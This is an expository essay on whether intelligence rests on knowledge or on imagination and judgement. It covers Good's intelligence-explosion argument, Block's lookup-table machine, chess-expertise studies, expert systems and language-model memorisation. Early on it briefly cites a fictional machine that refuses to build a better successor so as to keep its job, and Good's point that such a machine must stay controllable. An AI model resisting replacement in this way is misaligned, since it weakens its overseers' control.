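# Whether intelligence depends on knowledge, imagination or judgement, and what this means for ultraintelligent machines

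## What is an ultraintelligent machine, and why ask what intelligence consists of?

An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Most writers now call this idea, or something close to it, superintelligence. The older term comes from the British statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. He held that its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

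The worry about ultraintelligent machines is older than the term. In his lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) traces it to a remark Turing made in 1951. Turing said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, and people would then feel greatly humbled even if they could still turn off the power.

Machines already hold far more information than any person, but whether this could ever amount to superior intelligence depends on what intelligence consists of. It may consist mainly of having much knowledge, well organised and quickly recalled, or it may also require imagination, insight or judgement that no amount of knowledge can supply. Good wrote things that favour each answer, and the choice between them matters because of how he defined an ultraintelligent machine.

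### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good needed only a few lines for his best-known argument. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, far surpass every intellectual activity of any person.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
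5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good did not spell out the repetition in step 4, which assumes that each machine can improve on itself and not merely on what people could have designed. He considered one obstacle, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

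Good also thought that ultraintelligence was not far beyond ordinary intelligence. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine only as intelligent as a person, because having children is an easier way to produce human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but if one could be built, he thought it fairly probable that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. He supposed that a well-designed machine of about 10<sup>9</sup> components might be taught to become ultraintelligent, and that a much more carelessly designed machine of 10<sup>13</sup> might do equally well. He gave no calculation for either guess. Both suggest that he thought a superior mind differs from an ordinary one largely in its amount of machinery, rather than its amount of knowledge. He put the chance that an ultraintelligent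 machine would be built in the twentieth century at better than even, but none was built.

### Where the question enters

The word "all" is important in the definition. A machine that knew far more than any person would surpass everyone at answering questions of fact, but it would not be ultraintelligent if it were no better than most people at devising an experiment or telling a sound plan from a foolish one. Knowledge alone would make a machine ultraintelligent only if knowing enough also caused it to invent better and choose more wisely.

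The explosion argument also depends on this condition, because it relies on machines designing better machines. A computer that holds every engineering textbook and patent knows more engineering than any engineer, but whether it can also design a better machine than any of them seems to be a different question.

A later exchange shows how easy it is to slide from one to the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to revive the subject, defines superintelligences as intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many very general domains. Good's definition had "all" instead of "many". As Wilks reports it, one of Bostrom's examples is an extended version of Watson, the IBM question-answering system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. If Watson contained the Library of Congress, it would know much more than any human being and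 think vastly faster, which in Bostrom's view would make it at least weakly superintelligent.

Wilks objected that Watson did not understand the texts it searched. It applied shallow information-extraction techniques, which its builders had refined over a decade, to a fixed set of documents. It had no representation of what the documents meant. He added that Watson won largely because it could press the button without the delay of human nerves. This last point is weak, since pressing a button quickly does not produce a correct answer. His main objection is stronger, but it would not apply to the extended system if that system could read as an educated person reads. If the system could only match and extract phrases, a larger library would not help it much. Wilks and Bostrom differ here over how stored text becomes knowledge. Whether knowledge is enough for intelligence, once a machine has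 it, remains an open question.

### Chess, imagination and the hollow victory

Good expected that, until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, people and machines working closely together would perform the best intellectual feats. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had suggested to him in 1946 that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper", and Good thought that a chess player could already do the same. He explained that the partnership works because machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people have more imagination.

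Taken alone, that remark implies that intelligence needs something besides knowledge. But Good immediately added that a large part of imagination in chess reduces to routine, and that many ideas that require imagination in an amateur are routine for a master. A machine might therefore appear imaginative to many observers, and even to its programmer. He thought much the same was true of other kinds of thinking.

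An amateur who finds a surprising sacrifice has to come up with it, while a master may have seen fifty like it. Because the move is the same in both cases, an onlooker cannot tell from the move alone whether imagination produced it, and may mistake the master's knowledge for imagination. Still, Good wrote of a large part of chess imagination, not all of it. The master's memory also doesn't explain how somebody first found each routine.

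The same concern lies behind Good's proposal for "randomized chess". He noted that in ordinary chess a machine could now and then beat even a grandmaster by using an opening trap stored in its memory, which he called "a hollow victory". It is hollow, presumably, because the thinking was done by whoever first worked out the trap. The thought experiment of a machine with every answer stored is the extreme case. Good therefore suggested shuffling White's back-rank pieces at random before each game, with the two bishops on squares of opposite colours, and setting up Black's pieces as the mirror image of White's.

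He gave the number of essentially distinct starting positions as 1440. One bishop goes on any of four light squares and the other on any of four dark ones, which gives 16 placements. The king, queen, two rooks and two knights can fill the six remaining squares in 6!/(2! × 2!) = 180 ways. This makes 16 × 180 = 2880 positions, but half are duplicates because each position has a left-right reflection that plays in essentially the same way, leaving 1440.

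Randomised chess removes the benefit of what Good called "mere parrot learning" of the openings but leaves the general principles of the game unchanged. It is an early example of a test designed to take away memorised answers and show what remains. Some of what remains is still knowledge, because general principles are knowledge too. A player who knows that rooks belong on open files still knows it after the pieces are shuffled. The proposal therefore separates remembered sequences of moves from everything else, but does not separate knowledge from intelligence.

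### The "near magic" of recall

Good estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, or nearly four hundred a day for seventy years. He noted that a machine of the early 1960s could already store that many without much difficulty. If intelligence were a matter of how much a system retains, machines would have matched people by then. Good thought the "near magic" of ordinary human memory lay in recall, and that a machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once, to retrieve what it stored easily.

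He treats recall as a search by clues. Someone trying to remember a name thinks of whatever seems relevant, and uses these clues as a library customer uses index terms to find a document, with some carrying more weight than others. The brain must test many memories at once, because nerves conduct too slowly to check them one by one. The right memory brings to mind other clues that the person could have used but didn't, and these confirm that it is right. A wrong memory brings wrong clues, which may block the right memory for several seconds.

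Good saw that people can do more than retrieve associations they already have, because they also cope with combinations they have never met. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million possible pairs. He thought it hardly practical to hold a table of their associations in immediately accessible form on a machine that was not ultraparallel, though a modern phone could hold it. But there are about 4.5 trillion possible triples, and no one's experience of language includes more than a tiny fraction of them. People can still see that "ferry" goes with "fare", even if they have never put the two words together, because "bus" goes with "fare" and ferries and buses belong to the same group. Good considered estimating the probability of events that have never occurred one of the main difficulties of the whole subject. He expected it to bear on intelligence, which people sometimes define as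 the ability to adapt to new circumstances.

Good also proposed a mechanism for inspiration, based on the psychologist D. O. Hebb's theory that a single element of conscious thought corresponds to a large "assembly" of neurons that fire together for about half a second. Good supposed that an active assembly also rouses closely associated assemblies, too faintly for the person to notice. If the assemblies for "bus", "ferry" and similar things are often faintly active together, a new assembly may form that represents the whole group, and the person has acquired the concept of a vehicle. Because none of the preparation was conscious, the new idea arrives like "a flash of inspiration". Good said more than once that the theory was speculative. It treats the flash as a real experience produced by an ordinary physical process, which an artificial neural network might copy.

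Good does not seem to have thought that a large enough store of statements would make a machine intelligent. He wrote that the greatest mental achievements "depend on more than memory", though he added that simulating human methods of recall would be a big step towards ultraintelligence. He thought it very possible that natural language, rather than anything like formal logic, is an essential ingredient of scientific imagination. He also considered a baby's ability to grow familiar with objects and sounds more remarkable than any of its later intellectual development, so he thought most of the struggle would lie in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape. But he never said exactly what is needed beyond memory, and on his account much of it might turn out to be memory of an unusually well-connected kind.

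### Knowledge, know-how, imagination, insight and judgement

An everyday example helps to separate the terms. A man comes to his doctor with stomach pain and tiredness. She knows the usual causes, which are also listed in the guideline on her desk. This is knowledge, meaning information that a person or system holds and can use. When she examines his abdomen, she can tell one kind of resistance from another by touch, though she could not fully describe how. This is know-how, or skill.

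The man mentions that he has spent the month scraping old paint from window frames. It occurs to her that the paint may be giving him lead poisoning, which is not on the list. She is using imagination, the capacity to form ideas of things one has not observed or been told about, including new hypotheses, concepts and questions. Then she suddenly sees that lead would also explain the weakness in his wrist, which he had blamed on the scraping. This is insight, which means seeing that something is true, or how to solve a problem, without following a known procedure. She must still decide whether the idea justifies a blood test, and whether to start a treatment that has its own risks before the result comes back. This takes judgement, the capacity to tell which ideas, rules or aims fit a particular case and how much to trust them.

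People can have some of these without the others. A student may know the textbook by heart and never think of lead. Another doctor may think of ten exotic diseases for every patient and lack the judgement to drop nine of them. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) recalled an exceptionally intelligent person who was one of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his old school but couldn't put his swimming into words. Good concluded that, in a human being, the difference between understanding something and merely behaving rightly is mainly the ability to verbalise. That seems hasty, since someone might recite a correct account of the stroke from a manual and understand little of it. But the swimmer shows that a person can have a skill without being able to state how it is done.

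The example does not show that the five words name five separate capacities. Lead poisoning is in the textbooks too, in a different chapter, and a specialist in poisons would have thought of it at once, just as a chess master sees at once what an amateur has to invent. Someone who holds that intelligence is mainly knowledge will say that the doctor's imagination was good recall, prompted by the window frames, and that her judgement was her memory of earlier patients. Opponents will reply that plenty of doctors have read the chapter on lead but would not have thought of it, and would have sent the man home with antacids. The two sides disagree about whether this difference between doctors is itself a matter of knowledge, better organised in one head than in another.

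### Three claims

It is easy to run together three claims in this area.

- Knowledge is enough. A machine with enough knowledge, well organised and quickly recalled, would surpass human beings in every other intellectual respect as well. This is the knowledge view.
- Intelligence requires something further that no amount of knowledge supplies, such as imagination, insight or judgement. This is the further-capacity view.
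- No machine can have that further thing. Call this the impossibility claim.

The knowledge view and the further-capacity view contradict each other, as long as both sides mean the same thing by "knowledge". If knowledge includes knowing how to invent things and when to trust an idea, the knowledge view is true by definition and therefore uninformative. The further-capacity view becomes just as trivial if recalling a fact at the right moment counts as a further capacity, because facts that are never recalled can't solve a problem. The knowledge view, as stated here, therefore includes good organisation and quick recall.

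The further-capacity view does not entail the impossibility claim. Suppose someone proves that diagnosing well takes imagination as well as knowledge. This would show that a machine with knowledge and no imagination will diagnose badly, but not that a machine cannot have imagination. The impossibility claim needs a further premise about machines, for instance that they can only store and recall information. That premise needs its own argument, which observations of how doctors or chess masters think cannot provide. One can coherently accept the further-capacity view and reject the impossibility claim, as Good did on the most natural reading of him. He thought that the greatest achievements need more than memory, and he expected a machine to surpass them within decades.

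The impossibility claim does, however, depend on the further-capacity view, because if intelligence needs no further capacity, there is none for machines to lack. A machine that clearly had imagination would refute the impossibility claim as far as imagination goes, but it might not count against the further-capacity view, since its imagination could come from something other than its knowledge.

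### Large language models and the training cutoff

Most of the recent evidence about machines comes from large language models, which are artificial neural networks trained to predict text. During training, the network receives a passage and assigns probabilities to what might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's numerical settings, of which there may be many billions, to make the actual continuation more probable. After many such adjustments, the developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, often by reinforcing successful answers. Good had expected a large neural network, skilled with language, that would learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement, although he imagined its education would resemble a child's.

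What such a model has learned is spread across its settings, and nobody can search them like an index to see whether a given answer is there, so it is hard to tell whether the model remembered an answer or worked it out. Good had the same difficulty with the opening trap. The training cutoff, the date after which the developers included nothing in the model's training data, gives some help. If a model with a cutoff in January solves a problem whose first known solution appeared in March, it did not learn that solution in training. This can still mislead, because a model that can search the web may have found the March solution there, and the training data may have included an older solution that had gone unnoticed in a journal.

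## Would a machine with every answer stored be intelligent?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can answer anything a person types with a sensible reply, but finds every reply by looking it up. Its conversation shows no more intelligence than a chess win that comes from one of Good's memorised opening traps.

Block argued against the idea that intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. That idea grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. His example still matters for ultraintelligent machines, because if storing every answer is not thinking, a machine that does only that cannot think better than people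 do.

### How the machine works

People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of typed conversations possible in an hour is finite. Most of them are nonsense. A very large team of programmers picks out those in which one party always replies sensibly and records them on tape. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. The machine then works as follows.

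1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge answers with C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour ends.

A tidier version stores a tree. The programmers write one reply to each remark the judge might make, and below that reply the tree branches again for everything the judge might say next.

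Suppose the judge mentions that her sister lives in Leeds, and half an hour later asks where the sister lives. The machine types "Leeds" without having recorded the fact, because it is on a branch where all the later replies suit a sister in Leeds. Another branch, about as large, is stored for a sister in York.

Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compared the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Since the machine replies as an intelligent person would and yet is not intelligent, Block held that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, a view he called psychologism.

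He did not conclude that machines cannot think. He expected that any intelligent machine people build would have general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence would then be its own. He also separated intelligence from being well informed, since a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years can still be intelligent.

### How large the table would be

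If a conversation has 20 exchanges and the judge can make any of 10,000 sensible remarks at each one, the table needs 10,000 entries for the first exchange. It needs 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, for the second, because any second remark can follow any first one. For the twentieth it needs 10,000<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>80</sup>, which is roughly the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

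Even this is far too low. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, takes English to carry about five bits of information per word. A choice among 10,000 remarks carries about 13 bits, so the calculation allows the judge less than three words at a time. Another computer scientist, Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed remarks of up to 85 words and counted about 10<sup>367</sup> possibilities at each turn. Fifty exchanges would then need (10<sup>367</sup>)<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>18,350</sup> entries. (McDermott gives 10<sup>17,500</sup>, apparently through a slip in the multiplication, but nothing depends on the difference.)

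So nobody will ever build the machine, and any real machine that can talk sensibly and at length about anything must work in some other way. But we cannot conclude from this that the machine would be intelligent if it existed, or that a real machine that talks well must be intelligent, because there may be ways to talk well that require neither a table of stored answers nor a mind.

Block knew about the size problem and roughly estimated 10<sup>1500</sup> strings for an hour's conversation. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. He thought he had described such a machine without contradiction. He added that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber objected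 that physics limits the information in any region, however finely its matter divides. This seems to refute the suggestion that the tapes could fit inside a head, but not Block's main reply, which does not depend on physics.

### Is behaviour still good evidence?

Shieber grants that the machine is conceivable but argues that a judge could rule it out in practice. His argument combines sampling with storage.

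Suppose a system can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations. The chance that it will handle more than three quarters of *k* conversations chosen at random is less than e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. A judge can therefore infer from a modest sample that a system could handle a great many untried conversations. Real judges do not choose at random from everything they could say, so these figures are idealised.

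The table must grow exponentially with the length of the conversations it covers. Shieber generously assumed that the universe could store at most 10<sup>200</sup> bits. About 140 words of English can vary in that many ways, and people speak 140 words in less than a minute. Calculations that accompany Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, reduce the limit to about 27 seconds, because signals also need time to cross the machine. With realistic storage and a radius of one mile, the machine could converse for less than six seconds.

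One could therefore redefine intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. The philosopher Daniel Dennett urged this change on Block, who answered that making it would concede his point, since the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. Shieber agrees that the condition is internal, but thinks a judge can check it from outside, given very weak assumptions about physics. Both seem to be right, because Block was asking what intelligence is and Shieber was asking how anyone could detect it.

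Good behaviour over an open-ended range of situations is thus strong evidence that a system is not just a table of stored answers. It is weaker evidence that the system is intelligent, because the system could be using some other unintelligent method. Shieber claims only to have defeated this objection to the Turing test.

The machine also runs out of stored answers after an hour, while a person can carry on talking. Block replied that people have limits too, and that nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. But a person would fail that test because they died, not because they ran out of things to say. Block conceded that people probably have an unlimited capacity in some idealised sense, and that his machine lacks it. He pointed out that nobody can describe this capacity without talking about the mechanisms inside a person, which his opponents wanted to avoid.

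### Whose intelligence is it?

If the intelligence belongs to the programmers, perhaps the judge is talking to them. McDermott argues for this in stages. First, an actor answers the judge live, in the character of Aunt Bertha. Next, a huge troupe of actors records a reply to every possible next remark, so that they are always one exchange ahead of the judge. Then they work two exchanges ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole tree of possible conversations before the judge arrives. The live actor is not a machine passing the test, and McDermott finds no stage at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so on this view the table only relays their replies after a delay.

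Block had compared his machine to a two-way radio, except that the programmers never hear the questions. He gives a better answer in a footnote, where he says that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it came into being by a cosmic accident, without programmers, because its processing would be just as elementary. So his case does not depend on the programmers having written the replies, although he says that all the intelligence on display is theirs.

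McDermott doubts that the processing settles the question either. Programs called compilers rewrite other programs into equivalent ones that run faster, for instance by replacing a repeated instruction with many copies of it. Suppose a computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind were as intelligent as she is. Enough rewriting of this kind would turn the model, limited to one hour's use, into the table. McDermott asks at which step it would stop being intelligent, and sees no plausible answer.

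This makes the toaster verdict less obvious than it looks, though a series of small changes can add up to a large one. The rewriting also poses a difficulty, because the compiler has to work out what the model would say at each point in every possible conversation. The thinking, if there is any, seems to happen then, and the finished table only retrieves the results, much as it retrieves the actors' lines.

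### Is a language model a table?

A large language model also depends on a vast amount of text that people wrote. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares such models with Block's machine and contrasts retrieving answers from memory with processing questions flexibly. A language model might do some of each.

A language model has no room for a table of whole conversations. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, or numerical settings, and used random data to measure how much models can store. Random data has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the largest model could hold about 5.4 billion bits, or less than 700 megabytes.

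Morris and colleagues then turned to ordinary text and distinguished what a model retains about its particular training texts from what it has learned about the process that produces such texts. They count only the second as generalisation. As they increased the amount of text, the models memorised until they were full, then memorised less about particular texts and began to generalise.

Addition shows why a shortage of space might have this effect. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and each sum takes up to 11 bits, so storing every sum takes about 11 million bits. The rule for adding and carrying takes far less space and also works for larger numbers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the similar example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12. The table cannot supply 13 × 12, but someone who knows how to multiply can work it out.

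*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a score that captures this difference. A table with *m* entries of *b* bits each scores log<sub>2</sub>*m*/(*mb*). With 100-bit entries, the score falls from about 0.0001 for a table of 1,000 entries to about 0.0000002 for a table of a million. The score makes Block's verdict precise but does not independently support it, because anyone who adopts the score has already decided that intelligence means getting many answers out of little storage.

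The models that Morris and colleagues trained were small by current standards, and their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter does not hold for all models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for networks that had to memorise randomly assigned labels, and treats this as the storage the networks achieved, not the most they could achieve. More importantly, a model that generalises well overall may still have memorised the particular proof or poem that impresses someone.

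The experiments also don't show what kind of generalising the models do. A model might have learned which short combinations of words tend to occur together, and draw on something like a table of them. *Representation in large language models* points out that saying a model predicts the next word describes its task without specifying its method. A system that adds numbers it has never seen does more than store sums, but it need not have imagination or judgement.

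Language models therefore differ from Block's machine, which cannot use one entry to interpret or add to another. Billions of its replies may depend on the fact that Leeds is in Yorkshire, but it cannot apply that fact in a conversation that nobody wrote out for it. If knowledge is information that a system can use, the machine has very little knowledge despite its enormous store. People who think that intelligence consists mainly of well-organised knowledge can therefore agree with Block that his machine is no more intelligent than a toaster. His example shows that storage alone is not intelligence, but it does not show that a system able to connect and apply everything it stored would still lack something intelligence requires.

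## How far does more knowledge make a mind more intelligent?

On the knowledge view, an intelligent mind needs a store of knowledge that lets it recognise a pattern in new surroundings and combine it with others. Experts seem to have such a store, though Block's machine does not. They know more about their subject than beginners and think better about it, and psychologists have tried to find out whether knowing more explains the better thinking.

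### What chess masters remember

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess players of different strengths choose a move. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that he found no large differences in how they searched. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, or slightly fewer, and looked about as far ahead. But masters spent their time on good moves, while weaker players spent much of theirs working out the consequences of bad ones.

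De Groot also showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to set it up again from memory. Masters and grandmasters correctly placed 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces, and accuracy fell sharply below master level. When the pieces were scattered over the board at random, masters did no better than weaker players. This suggests that their advantage did not come from an unusually good memory, which would have helped with random positions too.

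William Chase and Herbert Simon ran the test again with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each saw five middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces. After one five-second look, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged at random, all three did worse than the beginner did on real positions. The master's score was well below de Groot's figures, probably because some of the positions came from weaker games or from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The three players scored 81, 49 and 33 per cent on nine new positions from a book of chess puzzles.

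Chase and Simon explained the results by "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that a player takes in as one item. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* compares this to remembering ten digits of pi, which are one item for someone who already knows them and ten for someone who doesn't. If short-term memory has room for about five chunks, a player who remembers twenty pieces must average about four pieces per chunk. Chase and Simon videotaped the players and treated a pause of two seconds or more as the start of a new chunk. Pieces placed in quick succession tended to defend one another, stand on adjacent squares or share a colour. Later computer simulations suggest that a master has learned about 50,000 chunks.

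The master's memory differs from the kind behind Good's "hollow victory". He recognised four of the nine puzzle positions, each within a second, but he rebuilt them only slightly more accurately than the five he did not recognise (83 against 79 per cent). He seems to have relied on parts that appear in many games, so his knowledge carried over to positions he had never seen.

Later work corrected the result on random boards. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and the strongest players recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, which would happen by luck less than twice in a thousand tries. The advantage was small, about one extra piece for every 400 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, compared with about five on real positions. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material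 generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) also covered other fields, including music and programming, and experts did better on scrambled material in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that may have gone unpublished.

The correction supports the chunk theory, because a few familiar groups will appear on a random board by chance, and someone who knows more groups will spot more of them. But the theory had to change when Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, showed players up to five boards in a row and strong players recalled more pieces than the original theory predicted. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that masters also use templates, which are larger familiar structures with slots for the details that vary.

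### Is intuition only recognition?

Simon, who was also a founder of AI research, concluded from chess that intuition is nothing more than recognition. When a master looks at the board, a familiar pattern brings to mind the moves that usually work there. These moves seem to come from nowhere because the master cannot observe the recognition taking place. Simon applied this idea well beyond chess. According to Farnam Street, a blog that draws on his 1986 article about managers, a manager has good intuition about organisations for the same reason that a streetwise person has it about the street, which is that each knows and recognises the situations that commonly arise there.

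If Simon is right, much of what people call insight, including the doctor's sudden thought of lead, is well-organised knowledge at work.

In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon says that people solve problems both by recognising familiar cues and by selective search, which means trying out possibilities guided by rules of thumb. Chess masters search too, even if no more than other players. A supporter of the knowledge view can count the rules of thumb as knowledge, but searching is a way of using knowledge rather than an additional piece of it.

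The memory experiments also don't show how masters acquired their chunks. A review of chess research, excerpted by the blogger Dienekes (2011), estimates that reaching master level takes at least 3,000 hours of deliberate practice. It concludes that practice is not sufficient, and lists general cognitive ability and a sensitive period for learning among the other factors. This seems to conflict with the earlier claim by Gobet and Simon that the few studies on the question had found no link between chess skill and general ability. If the review is right, two people can practise for the same number of hours and acquire different stores of patterns. Psychologists would attribute part of the difference to fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, as distinct from crystallised intelligence, which comes from learning.

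Players also choose what to practise. A player who reviews each lost game to find the mistake will learn different patterns from one who plays another quick game, and finding the mistake takes some judgement. So knowledge may explain most of what a master can do without explaining how the master acquired that knowledge. For people this is a serious gap in the knowledge view, but it may matter less for machines, because one machine can copy what another has learned without repeating the practice.

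### A discovery in two libraries

Experts mostly face problems of a kind that others in their field have seen before. Discoveries seem harder for the knowledge view to explain, since nobody knows them in advance. But in 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that the parts of a discovery can already be in separate publications before anyone puts them together.

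Swanson was interested in Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Medical articles reported that people with the disease often have unusually thick blood, platelets that clump together too readily and blood vessels that constrict too easily. Separate articles about diets rich in fish oil reported that the oil makes blood thinner, platelets less likely to clump and vessels less likely to constrict. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other. Swanson put their findings together and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

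This was a hypothesis rather than a deduction, because the thick blood might be a result of the disease, and thinning it might then do nothing for the patient's fingers. A small double-blind trial of 32 patients, published in 1989, gave the hypothesis some support. Among patients taking fish oil whose Raynaud's was primary, meaning not caused by another disease, the typical time in the cold before an attack rose from about 31 minutes to about 47. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not improve.

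Swanson had done no experiments, and every fact he used was already in print. Without those facts, even a genius would have had no reason to connect fish oil with cold fingers. The example suggests that a machine that has read everything could make discoveries just by noticing which facts belong together. Swanson's approach worked again in 1988, when he used it to connect migraine with a shortage of magnesium through eleven separate links.

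However, Swanson had to choose which two literatures to compare. Ten thousand medical topics make almost 50 million pairs, and many of them share an intermediate term such as "blood pressure" without pointing to a treatment. Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, that lists the terms two sets of articles have in common. This saved much of the tedious work, but a person still had to supply the question and decide which terms were meaningful.

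So having the facts is different from putting the right ones together, though the second may require only more knowledge. Swanson knew that Raynaud's is a disorder of the circulation, which is a good reason to look at anything that changes blood flow. A program with enough medical knowledge might discard most of the 50 million pairs for similar reasons. We can't tell from Swanson's example whether reasons like these always explain the choice of a question.

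### Building minds out of facts

AI researchers have also tried to create intelligence by giving machines knowledge directly. Early programs such as the General Problem Solver, which Simon wrote with Allen Newell, relied on general methods of reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, came to think that intelligence depended more on knowledge than on these methods.

In 1965, Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began work at Stanford on DENDRAL, a program that infers the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into. DENDRAL generated structures that fit the chemical formula and tested them against the spectrum. There were usually far too many candidates to test, so the program ruled out most of them at the start, using chemists' rules about which bonds tend to break and which groups of atoms are unstable.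 This knowledge of chemistry made a simple method of reasoning work.

MYCIN, another Stanford program, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred rules from specialists. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, eight experts rated its prescriptions for ten meningitis cases as acceptable 65 per cent of the time. They rated those of five Stanford faculty members as acceptable between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent of the time. MYCIN's builders then removed all its medical rules and kept the part that did the reasoning. When other researchers gave that part rules about breathing tests, it could interpret the tests for signs of lung disease.

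Feigenbaum concluded in 1977 that a program's power comes mainly from the specialist knowledge it uses and only secondarily from its method of inference. The MYCIN experiment supports him to a point, because the same modest inference program became competent in a second field once it had the right rules. But the rules were useless without some program to apply them, and people had written all of them.

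These programs failed badly outside their own subjects. Douglas Lenat liked the story of a skin-disease program that was asked about a rusty car and diagnosed measles, because it had rules about spots but no information that cars don't catch diseases.

Lenat had approached the problem from the opposite direction, with programs meant to make discoveries. His AM program of 1976 began with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. One rule was to look at extreme cases. After AM had arrived at the idea of a number's divisors, this rule led it to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM also rediscovered other well-known ideas in arithmetic, but eventually stopped making interesting discoveries.

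Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also change its own rules of thumb. It helped him win a national tournament of a naval wargame set in space, but it too stopped producing much that was new. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown later concluded that AM owed part of its success to Lisp, the language it was written in. A small change to a short Lisp program often gives another meaningful mathematical function, so some of the mathematics came from the language itself. Few other subjects have a programming language in which small changes so often give meaningful results.

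Lenat blamed this on a lack of knowledge. He argued that people learn things close to what they already know, and that his programs knew so little that they soon could learn no more. He therefore started the Cyc project in 1984, to give a machine the ordinary facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them. His team wrote these facts in a logical language so that a program could reason from them. For example, if someone asked for a picture of a happy person, Cyc could find one captioned "a man watching his daughter take her first step", even though the caption doesn't contain the word "happy". It could do this because it had statements to the effect that parents love their children, that first steps are a milestone, and that people are happy when someone they love reaches a milestone.

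Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that by about the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn mainly by reading, with people helping only when it got stuck, and that it would later make discoveries of its own. Lenat led the project until his death in 2023. By then Cyc had taken well over a thousand person-years of work and held tens of millions of statements, more than the ten million that Good thought anyone could learn in a lifetime. It had practical uses, including helping medical researchers search patient records using complicated questions. But it never became a general learner, and people kept entering much of its knowledge by hand.

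A supporter of the knowledge view could reply that Cyc had the wrong sort of knowledge. Much of what people know is not in statements, as Good's example of the swimmer showed. Large language models have since learned a good deal of common sense from ordinary text, without anyone writing it out in logic, so Cyc seems to have lacked a good way to acquire knowledge. This is a fair reply, but it shifts the emphasis to the capacity to learn, which is not itself a fact that someone can add to the store. A supporter might also say that Cyc still did not know enough, but that is hard to accept if no amount ever counts as enough. Lenat, to his credit, named a date by which his claim could fail.

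### Many copies, few connections

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that machines now have a much better way to acquire knowledge than people do. Many computers can run exactly the same model. Each copy trains on different data and calculates how its connection strengths should change. The copies then average these changes, so each benefits from what the others learned. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

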